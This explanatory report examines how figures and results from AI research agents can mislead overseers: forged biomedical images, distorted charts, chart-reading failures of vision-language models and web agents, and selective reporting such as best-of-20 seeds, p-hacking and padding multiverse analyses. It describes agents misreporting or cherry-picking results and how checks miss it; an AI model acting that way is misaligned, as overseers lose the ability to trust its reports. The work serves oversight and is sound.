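The best controlled test so far is by Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*. They took 52 real images from 16 published studies, showing Western blots or tumors grown in animals. They asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a version of each image in which the result appeared reversed. This typically took five to ten attempts, and they discarded the failures. They then gave all 104 images to 24 PhD researchers, all active peer reviewers with more than five years' experience.

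The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time on average, about the same as chance. They labeled 38.5% of the forgeries as fake, and 38.5% of the real images too. Like most peer reviewers, they had no forensic training. But they were judging whether images were authentic, which a reviewer reading a paper for its science may not think to do. The result applies to two types of image and to forgeries their makers were already satisfied with, so it doesn't show how often a random attempt would succeed.

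Luo and colleagues also tested three commercial detectors designed mainly for everyday images. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real image. The detectors scored 0.79, 0.73 and 0.49, where guessing would give 0.5.

These scores are too low for routine screening, because fakes are presumably rare and false alarms could outnumber them. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested a detector called Is It AI? on 48 blots made with ChatGPT 4 and 48 real ones. It caught 96% of the fakes but also flagged 46% of the real blots. If a journal received 10,000 blots and 1% were fake, a detector with those error rates would flag 96 fakes and more than 4,500 real blots, so only about one flagged blot in 50 would be fake.

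Specialist detectors may do better, but the evidence conflicts. On its product page, *AI-Generated Image Detection*, Proofig says its software catches 95% of AI-generated microscope images and wrongly flags fewer than one real image in 10,000. In *AEGIS* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of academic image, the best of nine specialist detectors distinguished real images from generated ones with 79.5% accuracy. Different test images could explain much of the gap. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), Bik, who uses both Proofig and Imagetwin, said the tools are useful for finding reused images but "not currently very reliable" for AI-generated ones.

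Even a perfect detector of AI-made images would be little help in checking a research agent's charts, because an AI system made all of them. The researcher Jinjin Gu told Times Higher Education that detecting AI use is different from detecting fraud, and recommended verifying where an image came from. Luo and colleagues similarly want journals to require original, uncropped images at submission. This would make forgery harder, but perhaps not for long. Schneider (2026) warns in *How AI will end science fraud* that AI tools can now invent convincing raw data too.

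## How can a plot of real data mislead, and do readers notice?

A plot of real, complete data can still mislead because of how it is drawn, for instance where an axis starts, how its scale is spaced or what the program averaged before drawing the line. A research agent can introduce some of these faults just by accepting a plotting library's default settings. Nearly all the experiments on such faults use charts from the web or charts generated for testing, rather than figures that research agents drew, so they are better evidence about readers than about agents.

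### The lie factor

In his 1983 book *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, Edward Tufte proposed a measure of distortion called the lie factor. It is the size of an effect as drawn divided by the size of the effect in the data. Both sizes are percentage changes from the first value to the second. An accurate drawing has a lie factor of 1.

A bar chart comparing accuracies of 70.0% and 71.9% can mislead if its axis starts at 69%. The second score is about 2.7% higher than the first, but its bar is 190% taller, because the bars show only the 1.0 and 2.9 points above 69. The lie factor, which is the ratio of those two percentages, is about 70.

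For bars, the lie factor is the first value divided by its distance from the start of the axis. Starting the same chart at 60 gives 70/10, a lie factor of 7, and starting it at zero gives 1. The lie factor doesn't depend on the difference between the scores, so a truncated axis exaggerates a chance difference as much as a real one.

A truncated axis can still be honest. Bars show values by their length, so cutting off the bottom makes their lengths no longer proportional to the values. Dots and lines show values by their position, which readers can compare without seeing zero. Sometimes zero is not a meaningful baseline. On a Celsius axis that started at zero, a patient's dangerous rise from 37 to 40 degrees would look trivial.

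When training runs are repeated, it is usually better to base the axis range on the spread between runs than to start it at zero. A gain of 1.9 points is large if scores typically vary by 0.2 points between runs, and unremarkable if they vary by 3. Readers can judge this from a plot that shows every run as a dot on a clearly labeled axis from 67 to 75. Bars would be misleading on this axis because it doesn't start at zero.

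### Axes and scales

An inverted axis runs opposite to the expected direction, so a rising quantity appears as a falling line. This is sometimes justified, as when a chart of rankings puts first place at the top. In other cases, readers have to notice the order of the tick labels to avoid getting the result backwards.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. This suits quantities that grow by multiplication, but not bars, because a logarithmic axis has no zero for them to start from. If the axis starts at 1, the bars for 10 and 1,000 have heights of 1 and 3, so a hundredfold difference looks threefold. This severely understates the difference, with a lie factor of about 0.02.

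A logarithmic horizontal axis can also hide how much extra computing time each gain requires. If accuracy rises by one point whenever computing time goes up tenfold, the plot shows a straight line, which looks like steady progress. But the first one-point gain, from 1 to 10 hours, takes 9 extra hours, and the third, from 100 to 1,000 hours, takes 900.

A dual-axis chart plots two quantities against separate vertical scales, and whoever draws it can choose the scales to make the lines match. For example, an agent's training reward might rise from 0.2 to 0.8 on a left axis running from 0 to 1, while its test accuracy rises from 69.4% to 70.6% on a right axis running from 69% to 71%. The two lines would coincide, and the reward would seem to track accuracy closely. If the right axis ran from 0% to 100% instead, accuracy would look flat.

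Cropping a plot's range hides part of the data. If two learning curves cross at step 60,000, a plot that stops at step 50,000 shows one method ahead but not that it later falls behind. Someone who chooses the stopping point to hide the crossing is reporting selectively, but an agent can produce the same plot because it ran out of time.

### Smoothing, averaging and error bars

Training curves are often so jagged that programs smooth them before plotting. A common method sets each new point to 99% of the previous smoothed value plus 1% of the latest measurement. If the noise at each step is independent, this shrinks it to about 7% of its original size, which can make an erratic training run look stable. The smoothed line also lags behind the measurements. If accuracy suddenly falls from 70% to 50% and stays there, the line still shows about 66% twenty steps later. A collapse right at the end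 of training may barely show in the plot. The usual remedy is to draw the raw curve faintly behind the smoothed one.

Averaging over dissimilar groups can reverse a result. In the following invented test, the new method does worse than the baseline on both easy and hard questions, but the agent tested it mostly on easy ones.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 90% of 800 | 50% of 200 | 82% |
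| Baseline | 92% of 200 | 52% of 800 | 60% |

A chart of the overall scores would show the new method 22 points ahead, even though it scored lower within each group of questions, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Every bar would have the correct height, but the chart would not show that the two methods had faced different questions.

Unlabeled error bars cause a different problem, because readers tend to judge a difference by whether the bars overlap. Suppose two methods have 20 runs each, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their averages differ by 0.64 points, just enough for a p-value of 0.05. Whether the bars overlap depends on which quantity they represent.

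| The error bars show | Length on each side of the average | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.22 points | A gap of 0.20 points between the bars |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.47 points | An overlap of 0.30 points |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 point | An overlap of 1.36 points |

So the popular rule that a difference is significant when the error bars don't overlap is wrong in both directions. In this example, standard-error bars that just touch give a p-value of about 0.17, and 95% confidence intervals that just touch give a p-value of about 0.005.

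Scientists also misread error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medical journals to a website that showed two averages with error bars. It asked them to move one average until the difference was just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many of these researchers had severe misconceptions. They did not adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, so labeling the bars might not have helped. They also tended to overlook whether the two averages came from separate groups or from repeated measurements of the same people, which changes the correct answer.

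### What people notice

*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the standard experiments on distorted charts. Each participant, recruited online, saw either a plain chart or a distorted chart of the same data. The distortions were a truncated axis, an inverted axis, a changed aspect ratio (height relative to width) and the use of areas to represent quantities. People who saw the distorted charts tended to take away the exaggerated message or, with the inverted axis, the opposite of the true one.

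*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues, 2021) reports that truncated axes made differences look larger to participants even after the researchers had explained how truncation misleads. In five studies, participants rated how large the differences were in bar graphs with full or truncated axes. Across the studies, 83.5% of participants rated differences as larger when the axis was truncated. A test of general skill with graphs did not predict who would resist the effect. PhD students in quantitative fields were also susceptible, though slightly less so than humanities students when neither group had been warned.

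These participants were rating impressions, so an overseer who reads the numbers before deciding might do better. But the persistence of the effect suggests that knowing about truncated axes is not enough, and that redrawing the bars from zero would be safer than relying on the reader to correct for the distortion.

Even a blatant fault can survive until publication, as the bar charts from OpenAI's GPT-5 launch show. One chart had equal bars for 30.8% and 69.1%, although the second score is 124% higher than the first, so its lie factor was zero. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the slides before the livestream, whatever review they went through. A plausible reason is that people preparing a presentation already know the scores, so they read the labels and barely look at the bars. Sam Altman's explanation was that the staff were tired, which gives no reason to think an AI system drew the charts.

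### Can AI models read a distorted chart?

An overseer might want to use a vision-language model to check charts. Whether the model can get the right answer from a distorted chart and whether it flags the distortion need separate tests, because a model can do either without the other.

Recent models read ordinary charts very well. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) adapted a 53-question test designed for people, using new charts and questions so that models could not rely on remembered answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%. The first two clearly beat the general public's published results, or scored perfectly, on 47 of the 53 questions. Claude's score is probably too low, because the automatic grader marked wrong some of its long answers that reached the right conclusion.

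One odd weakness was reading values from scatter plots, which GPT-5.2 Pro did correctly 33% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 7%, compared with 85% for people on the original test. The comparison is rough because the charts were not identical, but scatter plots are common in research and reading a value is about the simplest thing one can do with them.

Vision-language models read charts less accurately when the charts are distorted. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduces VisDeception, a benchmark of 800 pairs of charts. Both charts in a pair show the same data, but one contains a single distortion, such as a truncated or inverted axis. Without being told that a chart may be misleading, the model answers the same question about each, choosing from seven ordered options that might run from a strong decrease to a strong increase.

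The benchmark's Deception Score measures how much further the distortion moves a model's answer from the correct one. For each pair of charts, the score is |M − G| − |O − G|, where G is the correct option, O is the model's answer on the faithful chart and M is its answer on the misleading one. If the correct option is 3 and a model answers 4 on the faithful chart and 6 on the misleading one, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. The error on the faithful chart is subtracted so that a model that is bad at reading charts in general doesn't appear to have been deceived by the distortion.

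Of the ten models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average score, 0.099, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had the highest, 0.638. Scores varied widely by type of distortion. GPT-4o scored 0.02 for changed aspect ratios, 0.38 for truncated axes and 1.97 for inverted axes, so an inverted axis moved its answer nearly two options further from the truth. Eight of the ten models scored about 2 or more on inverted axes, while the two Gemini models scored 0.18 and 0.39.

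*The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found that inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models tested, and that altered aspect ratios did so for nine. In the 2026 study, aspect ratio had a significant effect on only one model. The two studies used different sets of models and somewhat different charts, so of these two results, only the one for inverted axes looks solid.

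Mahbub and colleagues also tried a remedy. One copy of the model converts the chart into a structured description with its data values, axis ranges and scale directions. A second copy then answers the question using both the description and the image. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.099 to 0.024 and GPT-4o's from 0.502 to 0.255. It made two of the weaker models slightly worse, because mistakes in the description carried over into the answer. Even with this help, GPT-4o scored 1.35 on inverted axes.

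The failures of the smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, illustrate why reading and flagging need separate tests. In some cases, the first copy correctly noted that the axis was inverted, but the second copy still reported the trend backwards despite being given that note.

### When an agent acts on the chart

The models in VisDeception are old by the standards of late 2026, but charts can still mislead newer ones. In October, *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported results for thirteen models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. It tested AI agents that had to look at a chart on a simulated web page, make a decision and submit a form. Each of the 140 tasks had two versions, one with a clean chart and one with a misleading chart, and was otherwise unchanged.

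The agents' average success fell from 77.4% with clean charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the misleading charts, at 54.3%, down from 85.0% with clean ones. When an agent failed a misleading version after passing the clean one, it chose the wrong option that the chart suggested in 616 of 689 cases, so the agents usually believed the misleading chart and were not just confused by it.

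The fault was a misleading annotation in 34 of the 140 tasks and a selective choice of data in another 26, rather than a problem with axes or scales. Some tasks closely resemble the GPT-5 launch charts. One showed groundwater with the tallest bar, labeled 29.8%, and surface water with a shorter bar, labeled 41.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, then corrected itself after listing the printed values.

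Warnings helped these agents only a little, as was true of the people in Yang and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues warned six of the models that the chart might be misleading and told them to check its axes, scales and labels. Their average success rate rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% they achieved with clean charts. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 solved 60 misleading tasks with a detailed checklist, up from 57 without it. The checklist corrected 20 failures but introduced 17 new ones, so the gain could easily be chance.

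Some research agents use plots to decide what to do next. In the second version of The AI Scientist, for example, a critic uses them to help choose which experiment to develop. If the critic misreads a distorted plot, the agent could develop the wrong experiment before a person has seen anything.

The strongest models of late 2026 may do better on these tests, but leading models are still weak at visual perception. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than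 with text.

That last result suggests that models may not catch their own misreadings by thinking longer. But the exam's printed examples involve counting coffee mugs and naming the colors of letters in a neon sign, so its scores are not error rates for plots. The scores may also exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the designers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, has the same limitation because its designers also selected questions to keep it challenging for current models.

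Consistency matters for checking papers. If a model reads each figure correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one figure in about a fifth of papers with twelve figures.

### Can AI models flag a distorted chart?

Misviz, which Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) presented in *Is this chart lying to me?*, is the largest open test of flagging misleading charts among real ones. It contains 2,604 charts, mostly from websites and online forums where people share bad or good visualizations. About 69% are misleading, and labels identify which of twelve faults each of these has. The most common fault, found in 32% of the charts, is a mismatch between the size of a bar or slice and its printed value, as in the GPT-5 launch charts.

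GPT-4.1 was the most accurate at deciding whether a chart was misleading, with 84.1%, but a program that called every chart misleading would score about 69%. OpenAI's o3 was best at naming the faults, and identified all of them and no others for 58.8% of the misleading charts.

GPT-4.1 caught 94.3% of the misleading charts, but the published results imply that it also flagged nearly 39% of the sound ones. In a batch of mostly sound charts, false alarms would outnumber correct flags, as with the detectors of AI-generated blots. If 100 charts in 1,000 were misleading, only about one flag in five would be correct.

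Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's mistakes on real charts. In 14, the model misapplied the definition of a fault, for instance by reporting dual axes because a chart contained several lines. In 10, it misjudged the size of a bar, slice or other shape. These size errors are worrying because checking the GPT-5 charts required measuring bars against their labels.

Newer models still raise false alarms. Seto and colleagues gave the three models from their reading test 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, along with a list of possible faults and their definitions. The right answer for each corrected chart was an empty list, but Claude Opus 4.5 reported 250 faults across them, GPT-5.2 Pro reported 418, and Gemini 3 Flash reported 625, an average of more than two per chart. Some of these are matters of taste, since the most common false alarm overall was that the chart was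 too small to read. The long list in the prompt may also have encouraged the models to report faults.

Claude scored lowest of the three models on the reading test but was the best at identifying faults. Gemini had the highest reading score and raised the most false alarms. Even if the grader treated Claude unfairly on the reading test, a high score for reading charts is a poor reason to trust a model to critique them.

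All these tests asked the model to look for faults. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda (2026) instead showed ten flawed charts to an agent based on GPT-5.2 and, without asking it to find faults, had it rate their appearance and readability on standard questionnaires. One chart received the maximum score on all five measures of appearance. Another scored 6 out of 7 on every question about how easy it was to understand.

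This is a small study with one agent and no fair charts for comparison, so it can't show whether the flaws lowered the ratings. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 missed the flaws, because the questionnaires had no questions about the charts' accuracy. But it does show that an automated reviewer's praise for a figure's clarity is little evidence that the figure is fair. The AI Scientist's critic has an advantage here because it is instructed to look for misleading displays.

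### Checking the axes instead of the picture

Much of the difficulty in these tests comes from having only an image of the chart. Tonglet and colleagues also built a linter, a program that applies fixed rules to a chart. It reads the labels and positions of the tick marks and checks for six faults: truncated, inverted and dual axes, uneven tick intervals, uneven bins, and items in an unconventional order.

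They tested the linter on charts they had generated with Matplotlib, a plotting library, so they could supply the true axis data. When the linter flagged a chart as misleading, it was right 99.7% of the time, but it caught only 52.2% of the misleading charts, mainly because it had no rules for the other six faults. On real charts from the web, the linter had to rely on another model to recover the axes from the image, and the proportion it caught fell to 20.4%.

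Research agents are much closer to the favorable case, because they normally draw their figures with code. A checking program can get the axis limits, scale type and bar heights directly from the plotting software instead of estimating them from pixels. It could compute a lie factor for every bar chart, or reject bars on an axis that doesn't start at zero. Rules like these would take little compute, and they would catch an inverted axis even after a long run of sound figures. They would need to allow exceptions, such as a ranking chart with first place at the top.

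A vision-language model could then check for things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether an annotation exaggerates the trend. Neither tool is likely to find a fault that arose before the plotting began. In the study by Seto and colleagues, all three models usually failed to identify problems including faulty aggregation in bar, line and area charts. A checker needs the measurements from before the averaging, or the code that did the averaging, to discover that an agent tested one method mostly on easy questions or smoothed away a collapse at the end of training.

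## How can true results, selectively reported, produce a false finding?

An agent that runs 20 comparisons and plots one of them can mislead an overseer even if every point in the figure is accurate. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid test with the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive 5% of the time. Over k independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

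These percentages count significant differences in either direction. If the agent reports only those that favor the new method, the chance of finding at least one in 20 tests is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

Tests are often correlated, for instance when an agent scores the same trained models on 20 similar benchmarks. If the 20 tests are perfectly correlated, they all have the same result, so the risk of at least one false positive is 5%, the same as for a single test. With weaker correlation, the risk is between 5% and the 64% for independent tests. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* (Ulrich and Miller, 2020) gives an example in which ten outcomes with a correlation of 0.2 have a risk of 34% instead of 40%. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is still one in every 20 tests, but it clusters them, so more sets of tests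 have none and some have several.

The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. But a reader can't apply the correction without knowing how many tests the agent ran, and a figure showing one result doesn't include that number.

### The best of 20 runs

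Selective reporting can also produce a false finding without any p-values. In the running example, the new method and the baseline both have a true accuracy of 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs. Suppose the agent trains the new method with 20 seeds and plots only the best run.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of k runs lands on average k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx standard deviations above the mean, where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a run scores below x. The formula averages all possible best scores x, weighting each by how likely it is that one run lands at x and the other k − 1 fall below it.

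| Runs to choose from | Average best, in standard deviations above the mean | Score in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 71.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 71.5% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 71.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 72.5% |

So the agent would typically plot 71.9% against the baseline's 70%. Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, so even an agent with a small computing budget can produce a fairly large false improvement.

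The figure might also come with a low p-value. If the agent compares the chosen run with one baseline run that scored 70.0%, and treats the 10,000 test images as the only source of random variation, the p-value is about 0.003. The chosen run's network may well be better than the baseline network, but the test can't establish that the new method is better, because it doesn't account for the variation between seeds or the 19 runs that the agent left out.

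Rerunning the chosen seed doesn't expose the selection, because the same code on the same machine should give 71.9% again. The number is real, but a run with a fresh seed would score 70% on average and would reach 71.9% only about 3% of the time. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classifies using one fixed seed for "replicability" as risky. He found risky uses of seeds, of this or another kind, in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

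*MedForge-RSI* (2026), a paper on detecting faked medical images, shows how this can happen. Its best single result was a score of 87.0, but the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5 when the team repeated it with two more seeds. The average of 79.3 was statistically indistinguishable from that of a control system that did no learning. The team reported all three scores, but a figure showing only the 87.0 would also have been accurate.

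### Four kinds of selection

Selection can happen at different stages of the research, and each kind leaves different evidence. The usual terms for these kinds overlap somewhat, but an agent could do any of the following.

| Practice | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| P-hacking | It tries several exclusion rules on the same results and reports the one that gives a p-value below 0.05. |
| Forking paths | It runs a single analysis, but chooses it after seeing the data. Different data would have led it to a different analysis. |
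| Outcome switching | It sets out to improve accuracy, finds no gain, and presents faster training as the goal. |
| Unpublished null results | It runs 20 separate experiments and writes a paper about the one that worked. |

A log of every analysis would expose the p-hacking, but even a complete log of the published experiment could omit the unpublished ones. Comparing the paper with the original plan reveals outcome switching.

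Medical researchers commonly record their plans in advance, but the outcomes they report often differ from the ones they planned. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) cites an analysis of Cochrane reviews, a respected series of medical evidence summaries, that found a major change of outcome in 46.8% of publications. Some of those changes may have had good reasons. The paper also cites a survey in which more than 60% of researchers admitted to reporting outcome measures selectively. Of the questionable practices in the survey, this was the one respondents most commonly admitted to and considered most defensible.

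### How a song made people younger

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) contains the best-known demonstration of p-hacking. Using only true statements, it reports a real experiment in which students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their dates of birth, than students who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040).

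The researchers then published what they had left out. The report mentioned 20 students and two songs, but the experiment had 34 students and three songs. They had also asked ten further questions, on subjects such as politics and Canadian quarterbacks. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants without deciding beforehand when to stop. The reported analysis adjusted for the age of each student's father, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

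Simmons and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by generating 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect and counting how often at least one analysis came out significant.

| Choice left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test after 20 participants per group, then add 10 more per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
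| Adjust for gender, test whether the effect depends on it, or ignore it | 11.7% |
| Run three experimental conditions and report all of them or any two | 12.6% |
| All four of the above | 60.7% |

An agent that can start another training run at any time can easily fall into adding data until the result is significant. In another simulation, a researcher started with 10 participants per group and retested after adding each new participant per group, up to 50 per group. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

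The simulations show what these choices can do, but they don't measure how often scientists exploit them. Ulrich and Miller also argue that p-hacking may affect whether findings replicate less than people assume, because it increases detection of real effects as well as false positives. If one in ten ideas in a field is right, and tests without p-hacking detect 20% of real effects and give false positives 5% of the time, about 69% of the significant results will be false. If p-hacking doubles both rates, to 40% and 10%, there will be twice as many significant results, but about 69% of them will still be false.

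This is a fair point about mild p-hacking, and a field that tests mostly false hypotheses will produce mostly false findings anyway. But the point doesn't apply to extreme p-hacking. At a false-positive rate of 60.7%, about 85% of significant results would be false even if the tests detected every real effect.

### Why a single analysis can be enough

Simmons and colleagues thought most p-hacking came from ambiguity about the right analysis, combined with a desire to find something, rather than from dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have the same problem even after running only one test.

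Suppose the agent compares the two methods separately on pictures of animals and vehicles. It sees a larger gap for animals, thinks of a plausible reason, and runs one significance test, on the animals. It would have tested the vehicles if their gap had been larger, so it had two chances of a significant result even though it ran one test. If the two comparisons are independent and the methods are equally good, the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, instead of 5%.

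Gelman (2016) writes in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that a valid p-value requires knowing "what analyses would have been done had the data been different". An honest statement that the agent ran only one test is therefore not enough to establish that its p-value is valid. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) makes this point formally for AI systems. A p-value that is valid for an analysis chosen in advance may be invalid if the agent chose that analysis after inspecting the data, even if the agent was not looking for a favorable result.

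Gelman and Loken admit that it might seem unfair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran, and it is hard to prove what someone would have done with other data. But they point out that the researchers they criticized never claimed to have fixed every detail beforehand. They also say the problem is much smaller when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. For example, if a method raises accuracy from 70% to 90% in every run, the finding doesn't depend on which pictures the agent chose to test.

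### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

There can be many defensible ways to analyze the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. The teams commented on one another's methods before submitting their final results.

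The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their prior beliefs nor other analysts' ratings of their work explained much of the variation in the estimates.

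Part of the spread probably comes from ambiguity in the question. "More likely" could refer to the raw difference between the two groups, or to the difference that remains after accounting for position and other factors, so teams that read it differently were estimating different quantities. Overseers of research agents face the same problem, because the questions people give to agents are often just as ambiguous.

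Other projects have found anything from sharp conflict to broad agreement. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, by Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on brain scans, and no two used the same workflow. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams studied how immigration affects support for social policies. A quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. By contrast, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, a study of a different brain-imaging technique, reports that at least 80% of teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people. But agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, because teams tended to reject some hypotheses that the organizers expected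 to be true.

Each team in these projects submitted its result without knowing where it would fall in the range. An agent that runs all the analyses itself can see the whole range and choose which end to report, and a reviewer would struggle to notice. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, collected analyses in which AI agents drew conflicting conclusions from the same data. For 31 of the 40 analyses they showed to human experts, most reviewers found no major error.

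### Selection in machine learning

Machine-learning papers often contain no p-values, but researchers can select many other things. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured several of these kinds of selection on 2,047 datasets, most of them fairly small. For each dataset, he compared a sound procedure with one that used the test results to make a choice, measuring performance by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

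Picking the best of ten seeds raised the score by 0.045 on average, with some increase on 92% of the datasets. Choosing a model's settings by their test scores added 0.040. Using the test data to decide when to stop training added 0.008. An agent does much the same when it saves checkpoints (copies of a model made during training) and reports the one with the best test score.

The seed effect vanished once a dataset had about 5,000 examples, but this may not hold for neural networks. Roth mainly tested simpler models on tables of data and says images and text remain an open question. Huang's image classifiers, described earlier, still varied from seed to seed.

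Language models' scores can vary much more when the test is short. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tested nine models on mathematics problems, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 percentage points, and was especially large on tests with only 30 or 40 questions. On one 30-question test, the improvements from several recent training methods were all within the original model's chance variation. The models are old now, but one question on a 30-question test is still worth 3.3 percentage points.

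The choice of seed can reverse a finding. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a method in which a model learns from its own most common answers. Accuracy rose by 4 points with one seed and fell by 2.8 points and 1 point with two others. An agent that had run only the first of these seeds would have reported an improvement without meaning to select a result. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) says it is likely that some researchers deliberately try seeds until they get good results, but it does not estimate how many.

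The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of seed. If two equally good methods compete on 20 independent benchmarks, each will win about ten, and a chart showing only one method's wins will make that method look consistently better. The choice of metric can also affect the result. Roth found that changing the metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of his datasets. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examined metrics for tools that break a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. On nine of the metrics, each of three seeds produced a different winner, which is consistent with the winners being random.

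Companies can also select among whole models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would still score about two standard errors above its true rating on average. But some versions were presumably better than others, so part of the winner's lead would be real. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

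Choosing the best version is a normal part of developing a model, but it is a mistake to report the score that determined the choice. Retesting the chosen version with new questions or new seeds, as appropriate, removes the part of its lead that came from luck.

Finally, an agent can make a new method look good by neglecting the baseline. If it plots the best of 20 runs of the new method and the best of 5 runs of an equally good baseline, the new method will lead by about 0.7 points on average. The baseline may also be a poor choice. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of the 76 that claimed to beat conventional methods, 60 had made an unfair comparison. Some used a slow conventional method, and others compared a fast, rough answer from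 machine learning with a slow, precise one from the conventional method.

McGreivy and Hakim used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten of the papers, and the conventional method won seven times. They chose mostly highly cited papers, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. They also suspect that many failures went unpublished, since 93% of the papers reported beating the conventional method.

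### Plotting every analysis

One remedy is a multiverse analysis, which means running all the defensible analyses and showing every result. If the agent could reasonably choose among two exclusion rules, three checkpoints, two metrics and four test sets, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 48 analyses to run. A specification curve plots the 48 estimated gains as dots, from lowest to highest. Rows of marks underneath show which choices produced each dot.

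A reader can then see whether the new method does better in almost every analysis or only under particular conditions. If the 12 highest dots all come from the same test set, the improvement may be specific to that set. *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, an Association for Psychological Science article on the red-card study, recommends these methods for researchers who can't recruit dozens of teams. They suit research agents well because an agent that has saved its checkpoints and raw data can run all 48 analyses without retraining.

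However, someone still has to decide which analyses are defensible. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that the method assumes every included analysis is correct. Suppose the new method wins only under a faulty exclusion rule. With one faulty rule and one sound one, it wins in half of the analyses. If the agent adds three minor variations of the faulty rule, it wins in 80% of them, and the result looks robust. Adding insensitive analyses could similarly hide a real effect. The proportion of wins is therefore not the probability that the new method works. Also, 40 significant results out of 48 are not 40 independent confirmations, because they all reuse the same runs.

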